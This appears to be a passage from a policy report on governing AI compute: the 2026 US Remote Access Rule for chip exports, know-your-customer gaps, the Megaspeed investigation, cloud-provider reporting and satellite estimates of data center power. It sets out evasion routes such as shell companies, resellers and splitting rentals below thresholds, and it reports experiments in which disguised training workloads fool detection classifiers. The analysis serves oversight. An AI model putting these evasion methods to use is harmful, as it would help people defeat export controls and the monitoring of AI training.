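By then, companies were making money from the gap that Egan and Heim described. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to an analysis by trade lawyers in the National Law Review (2026), partly because data centers there served Chinese customers. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the commerce secretary on 15 November 2026 about reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. BIS released the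 Remote Access Rule that weekend. It took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. BIS decides applications case by case.

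The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Johor imports chips for Malaysian customers and later rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centers operated by American companies.

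Data centers that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's chips across four connected buildings. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the computing power of several restricted customers at the same site. It is therefore unclear whether three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 5 million TPP each would need a licence.

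The rule also covers indirect customers. It can apply when a data center rents to a non-Chinese firm that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. Read literally, the last case includes a Singapore firm that runs a chatbot on rented chips and sells access to a business in Shanghai.

To show that it doesn't know of a forbidden use, a chip seller has to obtain evidence of the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers. If the data center can't or won't provide the evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This presumption is the rule's most useful feature because without it, sellers would be safest knowing nothing about how their chips are used.

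Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the deadline is 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough. Data centers that miss it "face future export restrictions", the only penalty in this provision. BIS doesn't define "significant volume" here either, though it presumably means the same 12,000,000 TPP.

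The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video or product a user sees. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, it can't generate new content, and the supplier has to file a report with BIS. BIS exempts these systems because it says they don't pose the same national security threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, and nobody could detect the switch from ownership records.

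A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. It probably lists the UAE because the rule restores older licence requirements for a wider group of countries.

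Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence in the five countries, provided the supplier reports every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They would give BIS a running count of the chips that American companies install in those countries, which it doesn't have for the United States.

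### What the threshold allows

Twelve million TPP is 758 H100s, by the National Law Review analysis. With newer hardware it takes only five of Nvidia's GB200 racks or four of its GB300 racks to pass it. Dividing by the 16 bits that TPP builds in gives a speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation that is 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in practice, which gives these training times:

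| Training run | One customer at the threshold | Ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 39 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 386 days |

Using 8-bit arithmetic, as some developers do for much of their training, would roughly halve these times. A Chinese company that stays just below the threshold would need about a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, or about half a year with 8-bit training, and far longer to match the largest models.

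A customer below the threshold can still train a good model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A cluster of 758 H100s would provide that many hours in about five months. The threshold is based on the speed of the chips, not total use, so a customer can run such a cluster for any length of time without crossing it.

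The new BIS figure is less generous than the Diffusion Rule's. That rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much, though it counted shipments rather than rented access.

### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider selling computing time is not exporting, since it sends the user no goods, software or technology. The whole cloud industry has relied on that advice. BIS also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

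BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. The agency's best argument is that the rule regulates the hardware, not the service. The export statute defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. BIS already asks where a chip will go and what the buyer will do with it, and asking who will rent it is similar.

This argument is strong for new shipments, where BIS clearly has power over the sale, and reasonable for chips abroad that are later put to a different use. It is weakest for a data center that was already serving Chinese customers when the rule appeared, because nothing there has been transferred or put to a new use. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift. That may be why BIS threatens those operators only with future restrictions.

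Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this control "is not, and has never been limited only" to direct recipients, and that it always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the real purchaser or used more than half of a data center's compute remotely. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

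Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past data centers "contestable", which understates the problem. The 2023 text didn't mention remote access, and the National Law Review's lawyers note that BIS left the rental business alone for years. In 2026 Commerce said in weekend guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China. Even then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, Commerce did not make data centers stop using the chips. In BIS's favour, its May 2025 guidance did warn that training models for Chinese companies could require a licence, which put operators on notice of some risk, but hardly of a blanket rule dating back to 2023.

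A court may not rule on any of this soon, because the export statute blocks most challenges. A ruling would most likely come if BIS penalised a company for an old rental and the company challenged the penalty.

Congress could settle the question for the future with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed versions in 2024 and January 2026, but the Senate has passed neither, and the bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill defines remote access by the distance between the user and the chip, so it could also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Texas. The Remote Access Rule doesn't cover that case, because chips that stay in the United States aren't exported.

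### How customers get past the checks

**Shell companies** are a long-standing problem in banking KYC. The rule asks about direct and indirect ownership, but data center operators usually rely on what customers tell them. A company in Dubai with a local nominee as its owner would raise no suspicion. American companies are no easier to check, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all of them from reporting their beneficial owners to a federal register that Congress had created for this purpose.

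Resellers add companies between the data center and the final user. A data center may lease a whole hall to a neocloud, which rents part of it to a software firm, which trains a model for someone else. The 2024 proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identification programs. The Remote Access Rule leaves the seller and the operator to get the information by contract, but each company in the chain has a commercial reason not to look closely at its customer.

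A customer can also split its demand across providers, for example by renting 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centers. A single training run is hard to divide this way because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites closely enough might make them "linked". But a developer can easily generate training data, run practice tasks for reinforcement learning and serve its users from ten places at once, and these take a growing share of AI compute. In banking, breaking up deposits to dodge a reporting threshold is a crime called structuring. Export rules also prohibit evasion, but enforcing them requires someone to notice it, and neither Commerce nor anyone else collects rental records from different providers in one place.

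Finally, know-your-customer rules do not cover developers that own their chips, because no cloud provider is there to check them. This exempts the largest American developers with their own data centers and anyone who has smuggled chips.

The Megaspeed case shows why it matters which of these routes a company uses. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarise a statement that the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice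 Department then took over a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement, and the company says it obeys the law.

The press has alleged much more. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that an October 2025 investigation claimed Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of Nvidia chip imports by Megaspeed after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission for shipments to Megaspeed.

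Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diverted chips and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed's largest customer was Alibaba, whose subsidiaries had lent Megaspeed money in June 2024. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* includes both accounts, and both can be true. If they are, a check of Megaspeed's owners would have cleared it, but a check of its customers would have found Alibaba.

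Under the new rule, Nvidia would have to ask about those customers before shipping more chips, and Alibaba's share would need a licence if it passed the threshold. If someone smuggled the chips across a border, as alleged, asking about tenants would not have revealed it, and officials would have had to count the chips in the building. Investigators visited in June 2025, but Commerce did not restrict sales to Megaspeed until November 2026, so better customer records might not have led to quicker action.

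### Which rules reach American developers

None of the adopted rules requires a cloud provider to check an American AI developer that rents chips in the United States. The adopted, pending and failed measures differ in whom they cover:

| Measure | Status | Customers to check | Covers US developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce cloud proposal, 2024 | Not final by the end of 2025 | Foreign customers of US providers | No |
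| California bill SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Anyone renting enough compute to train a very large model | Yes |
| Licence conditions for chips sold to China, January 2026 | In force | Remote users of the chips | No |
| Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | In force | Companies tied to China and other listed countries | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House only | Foreign users | No |

The January 2026 conditions (Federal Register, 2026) require Chinese buyers of approved chips to run their own "rigorous" KYC checks to keep prohibited parties from logging in. American officials have little chance of verifying these checks inside China.

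California's SB 1047 went furthest. It would have required operators of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s to establish the identity and business purpose of any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Operators would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the state's 2025 law on frontier AI left these duties out. An April 2024 framework by Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues similarly proposed that anyone selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware vet customers and report big purchases.

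Existing know-your-customer rules aim to keep compute from foreign rivals, so a government would learn nothing from them about the risk of an American company losing control of its own model. Extending the checks to domestic customers would require few new methods, because the large providers already know whom they bill. But it would take a new law or some use of the Defense Production Act, and the checks would still miss developers that own their chips.

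### Privacy, cost and lost business

Privacy is a serious objection to the 2024 proposal. It would have covered a foreign student renting one server for an hour. Since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, Americans would have had to identify themselves too. A compute threshold solves most of this. At two dollars an hour per chip, 758 H100s cost over $13 million a year, and a customer that size has already signed a contract, passed a credit check and probably been assigned an account manager. Commercial secrecy is still a concern, because under the Remote Access Rule a data center may have to reveal its customers to the company that sells it chips. BIS could let operators send that information straight to the government or to an auditor instead.

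Cost is a stronger objection. Banks filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the US government's 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators can read closely, and the United Nations drugs office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. A badly designed compute rule could also produce many reports and few discoveries. But the number of customers renting hundreds of advanced chips is tiny by comparison, so officials could look at each one. Much of the current cost comes from vague terms. Operators have to renegotiate contracts to learn about their customers' customers without knowing whether to count those customers together. BIS could settle that question in a page of guidance.

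Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opposed controls on cloud access in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*. It thought they would achieve little while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed small. It also thought they would push customers to foreign suppliers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and deprive the United States of its view of Chinese AI work.

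The first point has weakened with time. Nvidia's B300, which Chinese companies could rent abroad, has more than three times the TPP of an H100. The concern that customers will switch to foreign suppliers applies more to the 2024 proposal, which covered only American providers and their resellers. The Remote Access Rule applies to the chips regardless of who owns the data center. Chinese customers can still switch to Chinese chips, and then nobody outside China sees what they train.

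How much that matters depends on when advanced AI arrives. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, denying Chinese developers the best rented chips slows them when it counts, and someone might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s as a drawback. If the median forecast is 2050, the same policy gives China two decades to catch up and leaves the United States with less visibility. Because BIS decides case by case, it could in either case approve some large rentals on condition that the data center keeps records and reports on them.

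## What large cloud providers and data center operators can report

A duty to report large clusters would apply to every operator, whether its cluster serves paying customers or its own researchers, so it would cover developers that own their chips, which know-your-customer checks do not. Few companies would have to report.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about 25% of all compute sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so the other four average between 11% and 12% each. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, while the others rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

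Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to estimate how many of the world's AI chips have a known owner. Of 20.2 million chips (probably H100-equivalents), Epoch had traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies, some of them unidentified.

These are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the revenue that chip sellers report among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' guesses. For example, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. The method leaves out smuggled chips and doesn't show whether a delivered chip is running yet. A compulsory report would replace the guesses with counts from the owners' inventories.

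The companies that use AI chips don't always own them. According to Epoch, OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta presumably train mostly on their own chips, as did xAI before SpaceX acquired it. Reports from seven companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX) would therefore cover most of the compute behind the leading American models. That could change, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own more of their chips.

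Surveying only seven companies under the Defense Production Act could also save time, because the survey might not need clearance from the White House budget office, which is normally required for surveys of ten or more. But the office's rules presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches at least ten companies, and seven companies with most of the chips might count as most of an industry.

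### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud companies could play for regulators. As securers, they would protect the buildings, machines and networks that hold model weights. As record keepers, they would record who used which chips and for how long. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity, the type of work it runs and how much compute it uses. As enforcers, they would cut off customers that break the rules.

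The researchers rated record-keeping "highly feasible" because providers need most of the records for billing. Cutting off a whole account is just as easy, but shutting down one particular model is harder because the provider normally can't tell which model is running. They judged existing security good enough to stop opportunists but not state-backed hackers.

Reporting to a government is a separate duty. Heim and colleagues would often let providers keep the records and hand them over only when a customer appears to have broken a rule or a regulator asks. Very large training runs might justify automatic reports. This arrangement protects commercial secrets, but a government that hears only about suspicious cases depends on providers to spot them. Quarterly reports from a handful of companies would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to accuse a customer.

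### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Without looking at a customer's code, training data or model, a provider can still see a good deal:

| What the provider sees | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest job the customer could run | Hardly, since the provider assigns them |
| Hours rented | With the chip count, the most compute the customer could have used | Hardly, since the bill depends on it |
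| Network linking the chips | Whether they could all work on one model | Hardly, since the provider built it |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Constant traffic points to serving users, and very little points to training | Partly, by sending dummy data |
| Chip and memory activity | The type of work and a rough count of operations | Partly, at some cost in speed |

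Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected this kind of technical data to keep their services running well. Providers are least certain to have chip-level readings. If a customer leases whole machines and installs all the software itself, the provider may have only billing, power and network records.

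### Telling training from inference

In a training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), then the chips calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass) and update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on it. A developer can move the extra work around or slow it down but can't train without it.

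Earlier classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs into types, were about 95% accurate on data from a university computing center. Heim and colleagues thought that might still be too low, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. The users in those experiments also weren't trying to hide anything.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also tested attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they read nine built-in counters, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from the other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Over five further rounds, they devised 20 families of disguises for training and retrained the classifier to catch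 them.

The researchers tested the classifier on unfamiliar disguises by leaving one family of them at a time out of its training data. It averaged about 95% against disguises designed without inside knowledge, but only 43% to 87% against those designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. AI training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, with detection of at least 99.6%, because communication between the chips also revealed it. This is encouraging for large clusters, although the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips.

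The classifier also misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time. A provider that judged 1,000 honest customers on a single 30-second sample would wrongly flag about 30 of them. Watching for longer would help unless the classifier misclassified the same job every time.

The experiment's main condition is that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually rely on this when the suspect is a tenant who controls only its own software, but a government can't when the suspect operates the data center, because the operator could supply false readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to avoid this problem by clamping a current probe to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it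 had never seen, using 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

They also tested four ways to disguise training. For three of them, a classifier hardened against the other disguises still caught the training at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, among long stretches of inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, then recovered to at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the brief drop in power when the weights change. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would be a large loss on a cluster costing billions. But someone has to be in the building to attach the probe, so the method suits inspections, not quarterly reports.

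Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem than any of these disguises, because generating the answers to be rewarded is inference. A developer can generate them on one provider's chips and update the weights on another's, and the first provider would accurately report inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) had already listed classification that resists gaming as unsolved, and the 2026 experiments solve it only for some kinds of training.

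For the largest clusters, providers may not need to rely on a classifier, because they may have few enough customers of that size to contact each one directly. Heim and colleagues suggest asking these customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations against the technical data, and following up when the two disagree.

### A quarterly report on one cluster

Suppose a provider rents 100,000 H100s to one AI developer for the first three months of 2027. The figures below are invented, but a provider could fill in every row:

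| Row | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Developer's legal name and ultimate owner | Contract and identity check |
| Site | One campus in Texas | Provider's records |
| Chips | 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP | Inventory |
| Network | All chips on one fast network | Network map |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March, 90 days | Billing |
| Chip-hours | 216 million | Billing |
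| Average speed | 40% of peak | Chip counters |
| Average site power | 125 MW | Electricity meter |
| Internet traffic | Low for 63 days, high for 27 | Network meter |
| Likely use | Training for 63 days, then inference | Customer's declaration and a classifier |

A regulator can calculate an upper bound on training compute from just the chip count and the dates. The cluster's peak is about 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer can't have used more than 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic the upper bound doubles to about 1.6 × 10^27. Unless the report gives the number format, the regulator has to assume the higher figure.

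Other rows give lower estimates. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the total is 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and if training also ran for only 63 of the 90 days, it is about 2.2 × 10^26. Each adjustment relies on more information that has to be taken on trust. For instance, Nvidia's standard utilisation counter records how much of the time a chip was doing anything at all, so it can read 100% on a chip working far below its peak. A reporting form would have to specify which measure of utilisation to report.

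The power row helps check the others. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a whole site uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a site with 100,000 H100s would need around 140 MW at full load. A reading of 125 MW is consistent with that many chips, but 30 MW would suggest that most of them were idle or weren't there.

Even a perfect quarterly report would give only an upper limit on the computing power that any single training run used in that quarter. It wouldn't show whether the developer trained one large model or twenty small ones. If a run began in the previous quarter, the regulator would need that quarter's report as well.

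Reporting only each provider's total can also miss a training run that moves between providers. A developer could rent 100,000 H100s from each of three providers for ten days, one after another, and transfer the partly trained model between them as a file. Each provider would count about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well under a 10^26 threshold, while the whole run would just pass it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation. If the law required providers to report any customer who held more than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents at any point in the quarter, all three would report the developer, and whoever received the reports could add up the totals.

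### Operators that would report badly or not at all

The example works well because the cloud provider can compare the developer's account with its own bill. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no outside provider to make that comparison when they train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would require them to record internal use as if it were a customer's. This would close the legal loophole, but the government would still have to rely on the operator's own reports. Nvidia's sales records could confirm how many chips Meta bought. Broadcom, whose revenue Epoch uses to estimate Google's TPUs, might do the same for Google, but neither supplier could confirm how the chips were used.

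Some providers could lose money by reporting a customer's violation because they have invested in that customer. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, and a duty to monitor it closely would give Google an excuse to study a rival. Both problems are smaller if providers report fixed figures rather than opinions and send them directly to the government. Providers already need chip counts and hours for billing. Detailed chip readings would be new in some cases, and Anthropic would have reason to object to handing them over.

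Smaller cloud companies own some of the 3.36 million chips, about 17% of the total, that Epoch lists under other owners. A reporting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover anyone able to reach 10^26 FLOP within about ten months, without burdening most small firms. Resale is harder to handle because the same chips could appear in two reports unless each report names the physical site. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

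Colocation companies supply the building, power and cooling for other people's machines. They can measure how much electricity the machines use but may have little idea who is using the chips. The duty to report therefore has to fall on whoever runs the machines, with the colocation company's power figures as a check.

Foreign operators are the largest gap in reporting. A US agency cannot get a list of the chips inside China by sending out a questionnaire, and it can question a Singaporean company effectively only if that company wants something, such as more Nvidia chips. The Remote Access Rule uses that dependence to get information about customers. A regular count of the chips would have to come from the country where the data center is located.

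### Reporting laws written for other purposes

Malaysia is planning such a count. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said that some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers, and 55 are running. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) cites analysts who estimate that the projects with secured electricity total 12.3 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate that all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January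 2026, though many of the Malaysian projects will run ordinary cloud services.

Malaysia plans to collect both chip counts and power use, which together can expose missing chips. If an operator declares 20,000 H100s, the site should draw about 28 MW when busy. If its meter never passes 5 MW, an inspector has a reason to visit. Tom's Hardware objected that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, which is true if the chip model is unknown. The checks would work better if operators also declared models and serial numbers, which the minister didn't mention.

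The plan had already narrowed by 24 November. Johari told a local newspaper that operators would declare only chips under US export controls, and that his ministry didn't yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the lack of data was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose it and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The government expects to put a data center bill to parliament in 2027. Even if it passes on schedule, the first useful figures may not be available until 2028.

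Other governments collect data on energy but not on chips. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. That threshold covers sites with a few hundred H100s, as well as many ordinary data centers.

In the United States, H.R. 9183 would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill covers single facilities and connected groups, and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information. The threshold happens to suit compute governance quite well, because 50 MW supports about 36,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. But the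 reports would cover environmental impacts, so an outsider could learn at most the power figure and a rough ceiling on the number of chips. Because the reports would be yearly, a training run could also be long over before one came out.

Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill in June 2026, and it was still in committee in late November. It will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control, but the Senate would still have to agree. A separate bill, S. 4213, would have operators report each year to the states on data centers with a peak demand of 25 MW or more. Adding the number and type of chips to either bill's reporting form would take one more line, but the environmental agency and most states lack staff who would know how to use that information.

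## Finding large data centers from the outside

Outside observers can estimate the size of a large data center without a reporting law or the operator's help, even in China. Epoch AI publishes such estimates. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government could start the same work almost immediately with a small team and commercial images, and it would need no new legal power.

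### What makes a large site visible

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, which the operator needs because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The cooling units stand around the building or on its roof, usually as rows of boxes with fans on top. The second is a line of backup generators, mostly diesel, beside the building. The third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid, though in China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation.

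Epoch's researchers work out where to look mostly by reading company announcements, local news, social media and commercial databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

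In the United States, permit applications provide much of the remaining information. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application states their number and capacity. Operators often buy enough generators to power the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is close to the site's peak power. Epoch warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many local governments put these documents online, but practice varies between counties and much more between countries.

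### Sizing one site step by step

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is a good test case because the companies involved have disclosed enough to check the estimates. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite provides free images that are blurry but frequent enough to date construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the first land clearing at the end of May 2024. The researchers then bought sharper images and identified rows of rectangular units, each with 24 fans, as air-cooled chillers.

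Epoch AI estimates a data center's power capacity from its chillers. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity closely follows its size and number of fans. Multiplying the capacity per unit by the number of units gives the heat that a building can shed. Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the researchers divide by an allowance for those to get IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or 1.4 for most others, gives the power capacity of the whole site, including its cooling.

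For Abilene, the researchers compared six estimates of total power per building, some from their own calculations and some from direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. That is 1.43 times the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe had reported, close to the usual ratio of 1.4.

Crusoe also disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the reported power can be checked against the chip count. Each chip draws up to 1,200 watts, and Epoch multiplies that by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. Fifty thousand chips would therefore need 104 MW, almost exactly what Crusoe reported. Most operators don't disclose their chips, so Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, then divides the IT power by the power per chip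 to estimate how many there are.

Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. The eight Abilene buildings have 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in total, about 127,000 each, and 824 MW of IT power. Only SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has more compute, at about 1,475,000. The Abilene total includes a forecast for the last two buildings. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six, and Epoch assumes the other two opened around 1 November because earlier buildings took about seven months from a similar stage.

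### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as known chip counts. This range makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted its model using the same reference values. Its more cautious figure is that estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site estimated at 100 MW of IT power therefore probably has between about 70 and 140 MW.

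The method works very well when the researchers identify the equipment correctly. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW derived from the water flow in a permit. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are also difficult to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

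Outside observers can also mistake a finished building for a working one. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four Abilene buildings were operating. Days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, enough IT power for only two buildings, and Epoch moved the opening of the other two to late May. For a few weeks, Epoch's published figure had probably been about double the true one.

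### From one gigawatt to a training run

Power figures for the biggest sites now run to gigawatts, while rules and treaty proposals use FLOP. The conversion takes several assumptions, here mostly from Abilene:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total site power | The site can draw 1 GW | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | Total power is 1.43 times IT power | 700 MW |
| Chips | 1,237 H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | 866,000 H100-equivalents |
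| Peak speed | 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, in 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Average speed | 40% utilisation | 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | One run on every chip for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

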